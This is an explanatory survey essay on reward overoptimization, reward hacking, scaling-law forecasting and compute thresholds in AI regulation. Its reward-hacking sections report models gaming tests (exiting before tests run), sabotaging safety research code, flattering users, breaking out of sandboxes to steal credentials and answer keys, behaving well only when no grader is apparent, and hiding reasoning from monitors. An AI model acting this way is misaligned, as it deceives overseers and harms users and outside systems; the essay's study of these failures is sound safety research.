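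In April 2022, six months before Gao's paper on overoptimization, Anthropic described updating its reward model weekly with new human comparisons. Meta also updated its reward model regularly for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting more than a million comparisons over five versions of the chat model. Meta reported that a reward model's accuracy drops quickly on answers unlike its training data, so the team collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round. Citing Goodhart's law, the team also checked its scores against a separate reward model trained on public data. It saw no divergence and suspected that the regular updates were the reason.

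Meta's decision is well documented and follows from a simple explanation, but developers had acted on that explanation before anyone fitted a law for overoptimization. Meta's report doesn't compare Llama 2 with a version trained on one fixed set of comparisons.

### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Coste and colleagues (2023) built on Gao's work by combining several reward models. They reused the design with a gold reward model and trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four proxies score an answer at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.1, the average is 0.74 but the lowest score is 0.1, so an answer that exploits a flaw in only some of the proxies gains little. With best-of-n sampling, these scoring methods almost eliminated overoptimization and improved the final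 gold score by up to 70 percent. With reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reported less encouraging results. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models is expensive.

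Using an ensemble also means running every member on every answer. In January 2024, a Google DeepMind team proposed averaging the weights of several reward models into one, a method called WARM. A summarization policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. Google's 2025 report on its open Gemma 3 models lists weight-averaged reward models among the methods used to train them.

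The averaging of reward models in Gemma is probably the best example of overoptimization research reaching a released model. The method is based on the explanation that separately trained reward models make partly different errors and that averaging keeps what they agree on. It doesn't use Gao's formulas. The Gemma report doesn't measure how much the averaging helped.

### DeepSeek-R1's choice of reward

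DeepSeek went further and removed the learned reward model from most of its training. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training a language model to reason through mathematics, coding and logic problems. The first version, R1-Zero, received rewards only from fixed rules. One rule compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. Another checked that the model put its reasoning between the required markers.

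The team made this choice because it found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining one takes extra computation and complicates the process.

Rules can't grade an essay or a piece of advice, so the final R1 model also learned from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In one training run in the report, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The team therefore used rewards from these two models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

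The limited dose still seems to have been useful. These are scores before and after that final stage, which also included more training on reasoning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The first two tests use a language model as the judge, so some of those gains could come from learning to score well with a judge rather than from better answers. But the Codeforces rating rose, so the team seems to have avoided the damage it had seen in its experiment.

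DeepSeek documented its decision about overoptimization more clearly than any other developer, and direct observation seems to have driven that decision. DeepSeek cites Gao and colleagues when explaining why it gave up on a learned model that would grade each step of the reasoning. But its own training curve would have been enough to justify the decision, and in its report it never fits the overoptimization laws or uses them to choose a stopping point. Following the laws would also have meant a different response, such as using a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons.

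### Why reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty

Once a program could check the answers, several teams also stopped using the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no KL term. Its developers argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, says that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that the benefit did not justify the computation needed to run a second copy of the model. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty.

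These recipes kept clipping, a different limit. It compares a token's new probability with its probability just before the update, and removes any benefit from pushing the ratio beyond a set range. The upper end is commonly 1.2, but DAPO raised it to 1.28, according to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025). Mistral also raised it so that rare but useful steps could become more common. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates, so ten successive increases of 28 percent can make a token about 12 times more likely.

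Clipping keeps training stable but doesn't hold the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does. Developers can drop the penalty when the reward checks for correct answers, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has moved. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty (β = 0.001) but replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift since the last replacement rather than since the start of training.

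Dropping the penalty can weaken a model's general abilities even when the reward is reliable. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, a model trained without the penalty did better on a reasoning test at most points in training than one trained with it. But it did consistently worse on general tests, apparently because it forgot more of what it had known.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

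Chat assistants still depend on human approval, and this can go wrong. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

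OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and so did trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. The user trials probably couldn't have caught the problem, because they measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

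OpenAI then changed its release process in response to the public failure. It said it would treat problems with behavior, including deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add sycophancy evaluations, and let some users opt in to test models early. Researchers had described both overoptimization and sycophancy years earlier, but in its account of the changes, OpenAI didn't credit that work for the new checks.

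### Tests and rubrics can be gamed too

A checkable reward is also a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid argument. Similarly, a program can pass coding tests by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem.

Some studies find that training tolerates a fairly unreliable checker, and others find that training amplifies cheating. To learn why the results differ, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a tiny model that multiplies single digits. Their checker accepted the correct answer to each of 64 problems plus one particular wrong answer.

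In theory, training with a KL penalty only filters the starting model's answers. At the optimum, every rewarded answer becomes more likely by the same factor. If 40 percent of a model's answers are correct and rewarded, 10 percent are wrong but rewarded, and training removes the rest, the shares become 80 and 20 percent. One in five rewarded answers is wrong both before and after training, regardless of the penalty's strength.

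Real training differed from this because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13 percent to 2.5 percent, because the checker still penalized each of those answers on the other 63 problems. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with wide variation between runs. True accuracy was 97 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second, though the checker made the same number of mistakes in both.

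The resulting advice is to fix the checker errors that the model can exploit across many problems. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Developers couldn't get this useful advice from an error count alone, but the model had only about 100,000 parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

Rubrics extend checking to open-ended answers. A rubric lists criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's side effects, and a language model grades whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models from different developers check the results. With a weak grader, the training score rose a lot, but the stronger graders did not confirm the gains.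 For example, the weak grader gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a point.

A stronger grader reduced the problem considerably, but the trained model still overoptimized the rubrics, as models do with reward models, because the rubrics left things out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

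### When cheating spreads

Until late 2025, the main worry about reward hacking was that it made answers worse. That November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One method was to exit the program before any test ran, so that the code appeared to pass.

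As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. It also reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training later made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it carried out tasks on its own.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model learns from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character in general, so rewarding cheating strengthens its other bad traits too. If so, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable should break the association. Tan, Wichers and their colleagues had already introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, for training on written examples. In Anthropic's experiments, it reduced the other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, although the model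 still cheated almost all the time.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in production training. Of the safety decisions in this area, the decision to use it depends most on an explanation, because permitting cheating makes sense only with a theory of how the behavior spreads. Without one, someone who saw the cheating would want to forbid it.

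### Testing the explanation

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which could be passed only by cheating, and hinted at how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time and became more misaligned. Models given an inoculation prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

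Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's beliefs before the training. They wrote about 56,000 artificial documents, some 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. After reading them, the model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

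This makes Anthropic's explanation harder to apply but doesn't refute it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said without undoing the older association. Documents that linked reward hacking to unrelated ethical views had no older association to overcome, and they did shape the model's later behavior as intended.

Inoculation prompting has given mixed results. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reported a clearer result for cheating. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole nearly every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

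Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation may only hide the misbehavior. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the misbehavior. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to Anthropic's production training.

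Anthropic's follow-up suggests that cheating can spread even in a model that looks well behaved. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. When there was no apparent grader, the trained model seemed aligned, and the team found no sign of the research sabotage that the 2025 study had reported.

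Qi and colleagues recommend attacking training environments to find their loopholes, monitoring what models do in training, and using inoculation prompting for the cheating that gets through. Anthropic already reports on reward hacking before release, as in the alignment assessment in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). In September, after Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

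## Scaling laws in safety evaluations and regulation

Developers can test for reward hacking only once they have a model. They and regulators also want to know beforehand how capable a model will be, so that they can prepare the right tests and protections. The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws predict loss from training compute, but this isn't enough because abilities don't follow loss closely.

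### Predicting GPT-4 from small models

OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. The models in the fit used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The team made its prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it.

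A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so the team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

If k were 0.1, a thousand times more computation would halve the left-hand side. If the small model solved a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, the large one would solve it in about 32 percent.

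The team recorded these predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore can't predict an ability that small models lack, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Trends can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a gamble was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did much better, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

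OpenAI used the predictions to gain confidence in the training run. In its report, OpenAI argues that forecasts can also improve decisions about safety and deployment, but it does not name any decision that these forecasts changed.

### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes the idea, small models do no better than chance at a task, but models beyond a certain scale do far better. Multi-step reasoning was one example. If dangerous abilities behaved this way, tests on today's model would give little warning about the next one.

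Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a correct answer is k tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k.

In the table below, the loss per token halves whenever the model grows tenfold, which is close to what the Chinchilla formula gives for the removable loss.

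| Relative model size | Loss per token | Accuracy per token, p | 10-token answers, p¹⁰ | 30-token answers, p³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 47% |

Someone who tested only 30-token answers would see almost no correct answers from the first three models and then a rapid rise in accuracy, although the loss fell by the same factor from each model to the next. A small test can also miss low accuracy. The smallest model gets 0.03 percent of the 10-token answers right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions.

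Taking logarithms removes the jump, because −log(p^k) is k times the loss per token. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, published a month before the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, used the logarithm of the pass rate in much the same way.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a starker case, in which a model's underlying score is z = a log s + b, where s is its scale, and the test reports only whether z is above a pass mark. As scale increases, z rises smoothly, but the reported result jumps from 0 to 1.

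The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct. Code that is 95 percent right may not run, and a cyberattack that is mostly right may also fail. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers could have predicted the jump by measuring p in smaller models.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Du and colleagues tested the argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored intermediate training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by the loss at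 which it appears, not by model size.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong choices. Suppose a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.3. If the other three get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.4, it doesn't. Even a perfect forecast of the correct choice's probability can therefore fail to predict the model's score.

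*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that the jumps disappear, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks where performance remained discontinuous under other metrics. It also criticizes a measure of emergence that divides the total improvement by the median step between neighboring models. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10. The ratio is 8.5, which falls below the cutoff for emergence even though the last step was 70 points.

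Some of the best evidence for real jumps comes from small models that researchers can train many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. Across random seeds, the results formed two clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether the scoring caused this, the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any single token, which changes continuously, and the two clusters remained. A jump between two model sizes, each trained once, could therefore be partly due to the random seed.

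*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Lu and colleagues instead attributed the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

So the way tests are scored explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. Under the quanta theory of Michaud and colleagues, a network can learn each skill abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. None of these experiments shows whether a dangerous ability in a large model would develop gradually.

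It is hard to find a developer that says it changed its safety tests because of this dispute, though forecasters often use smoother quantities as an intermediate step. For Llama 3, Meta first predicted the loss on correct answers to a science test and then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. This approach also follows from the simpler observation that scaling laws predict loss, not test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents. Some predict a test score directly from computation or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences. Safety tests still commonly count complete successes, which is reasonable when the harm depends on finishing the task.

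### Forecasting rare behaviors

A behavior can also seem to appear suddenly because more people use the model. A developer might test a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each test prompt with a particular harmful behavior, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts.

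Researchers found that the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability of triggering a given behavior followed a power law in the number of prompts tested. Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test prompts triggers the behavior with probability e^(−10), or about once in 22,000 attempts. If the 10 in that exponent shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in prompts, it falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. The worst of a million prompts would then trigger the behavior about 0.6 percent of the time, or about 130 times as often.

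In experiments, such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. The method is a fitted law with some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold for people trying to misuse a model. A developer could use the forecast to decide whether a safeguard is good enough for a wide release, but no developer seems to have credited it in a published release decision.

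### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators used training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability. This is practical because a developer can estimate computation before training, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and nobody has to agree on a test of ability first.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
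| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | In force |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from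 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it treated the same amount of computation as riskier for those models.

A model with 70 billion parameters crosses the European threshold after about 24 trillion training tokens and the Californian one after about 238 trillion, according to the formula C ≈ 6ND. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two thresholds.

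Scaling laws are the rationale for these rules, since more computation lowers the loss and models with lower loss are usually more capable. But the curves are smooth, so they don't show where to set a threshold, and nobody derived 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations from a predicted ability. Regulators also didn't need an explanation of why the loss follows a power law.

Even before reasoning models, developers had seen that the amount of computation used in training could be a poor guide to a model's capability. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount, and Chinchilla was clearly better.

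### Effective compute in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must test its models for dangerous abilities. The first version, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as additional computation. A model trained with twice the computation and a method twice as efficient would count as a fourfold increase.

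Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a fourfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about 22 percent. Anthropic's trigger for new tests was thus closely tied to a fitted law, although the company published little about how it calculated the figure.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed the policy to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in the areas relevant to risk, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The second condition covers gains that pretraining loss does not measure. The policy's third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on risk reports that the company publishes every few months, so the timing of risk assessment now depends partly on a schedule where it previously depended on compute.

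### What reasoning models changed

In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws on advanced AI were mostly based on the assumption that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, began growing almost twice as fast around April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

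The clearest numbers come from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
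| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their abilities. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

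The legal thresholds in the EU AI Act and SB 53 reflect training after pretraining better than loss does, because both laws count the computation spent on it. But they count every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more or less ability than one spent on predicting text.

The thresholds also ignore the computation a model uses when answering. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer uses about 100 times as much computation as when it writes 300. The computation used to train it is the same, but its answers may be much better.

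Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, also weakens the link between training computation and capability. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with R1's help. The Qwen model solved 72.6 percent of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of either threshold. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting computation used to generate synthetic training data, but a regulator may struggle to count it when the data comes from another company's model.

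### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss capable models.

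The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter noted in reply that "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, the disclosure is a serious problem for SB 53's definition, because a model below the threshold can be better than older models above it.

Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. Computation would still matter, but more of it would go into experiments and synthetic data.

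Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, make that gap look much smaller for Anthropic. Limiting the rule to large developers would also address part of Sacks's objection.

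Regulators had not changed their compute thresholds by the fall. In October, Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ for the EU and 10²⁶ for California and New York. Anthropic was circulating a draft US bill that month whose strongest restriction depended on risk instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That test fits the purpose better than a compute threshold does, but someone has to estimate the risk.

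### A proposal to limit loss itself

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on November 22 that developers should go back to pretraining loss, using it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

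Loss has advantages for this purpose. It doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count does not.

The proposal is urgent because OpenAI's loss has been falling fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

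Models' abilities did not improve in step with their pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. When loss began falling faster in 2026, the capabilities index did not speed up as much. A limit on loss would have been least restrictive in the years when reasoning models improved most.

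Losses are also difficult to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

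Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan lists subtler changes, such as lowering the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining. Much of the drop in loss comes in that final phase, so a developer could skip part of it to keep the loss higher and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse.

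Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on weaker models, giving badly designed rewards more chances to teach cheating. He compared four Claude models that had gone through similar training after pretraining. Misalignment scores on an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Stronger pretrained models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor.

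Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, as long as a competent third party enforces it. They think it would slow progress even if companies found some ways around it. They worry mainly that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and a company that broke it could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too.

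Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what models can do once all training is finished, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they could test models before release. Anthropic has also said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay does not depend on a threshold of loss or computation.

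## Whether practice would have changed without the theory

Regulators set compute thresholds without knowing why loss falls as models grow, and developers chose many training settings without a theory. Researchers have argued for years about whether this matters. The question is hard to settle because a theory can precede a change in practice, and even inspire it, without being necessary for it, since someone might have found the same rule by experiment a year later.

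### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made useful discoveries, and according to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi meant that machine learning relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

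The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering has almost always preceded theory, as the telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also thought it dangerous to insist on theory, because researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Training them was not guaranteed to converge, so researchers favored methods they could prove things about.

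LeCun's examples show that nobody needed thermodynamics to invent the steam engine, but not that later engines would have improved as much without it. Simon and colleagues use the airplane to make the opposite point, since aerodynamic theory grew out of early flight and then made better aircraft possible. Cryptography is one exception to LeCun's pattern. Windows on Theory likens the field before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy, and Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography before the systems that now protect internet traffic existed.

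The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun knew by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) added that rigor mainly meant better experiments.

One of the speech's examples of unstable training supports this. A colleague traced the problem to a change in rounding that had turned one of Adam's constants from 0.999 into 1. Each new gradient normally gets a weight of 0.001 in Adam's running average, but with the constant at 1 it gets none, and the program ends up dividing by zero. Finding the bug required careful checking but no theory of deep learning. Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to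 see which matter, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Kalra and Barkeshli used much the same approach to find which part of μP mattered most.

### Four examples of useful theory

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that theory is already useful, even though it plays little part in daily work. Their examples are scaling laws, learning-rate transfer, data attribution and new optimizers. They call these "local theories" of small pieces of deep learning, which can help developers long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

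Scaling laws are a weak example of theory changing practice, because developers needed only the fitted curves, not the first-principles theory that Simon and colleagues want. Optimizers are a better example, because an explanation of Shampoo helped produce Muon, although it doesn't fully explain Muon's success. Simon and colleagues list the question of why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods as an open problem.

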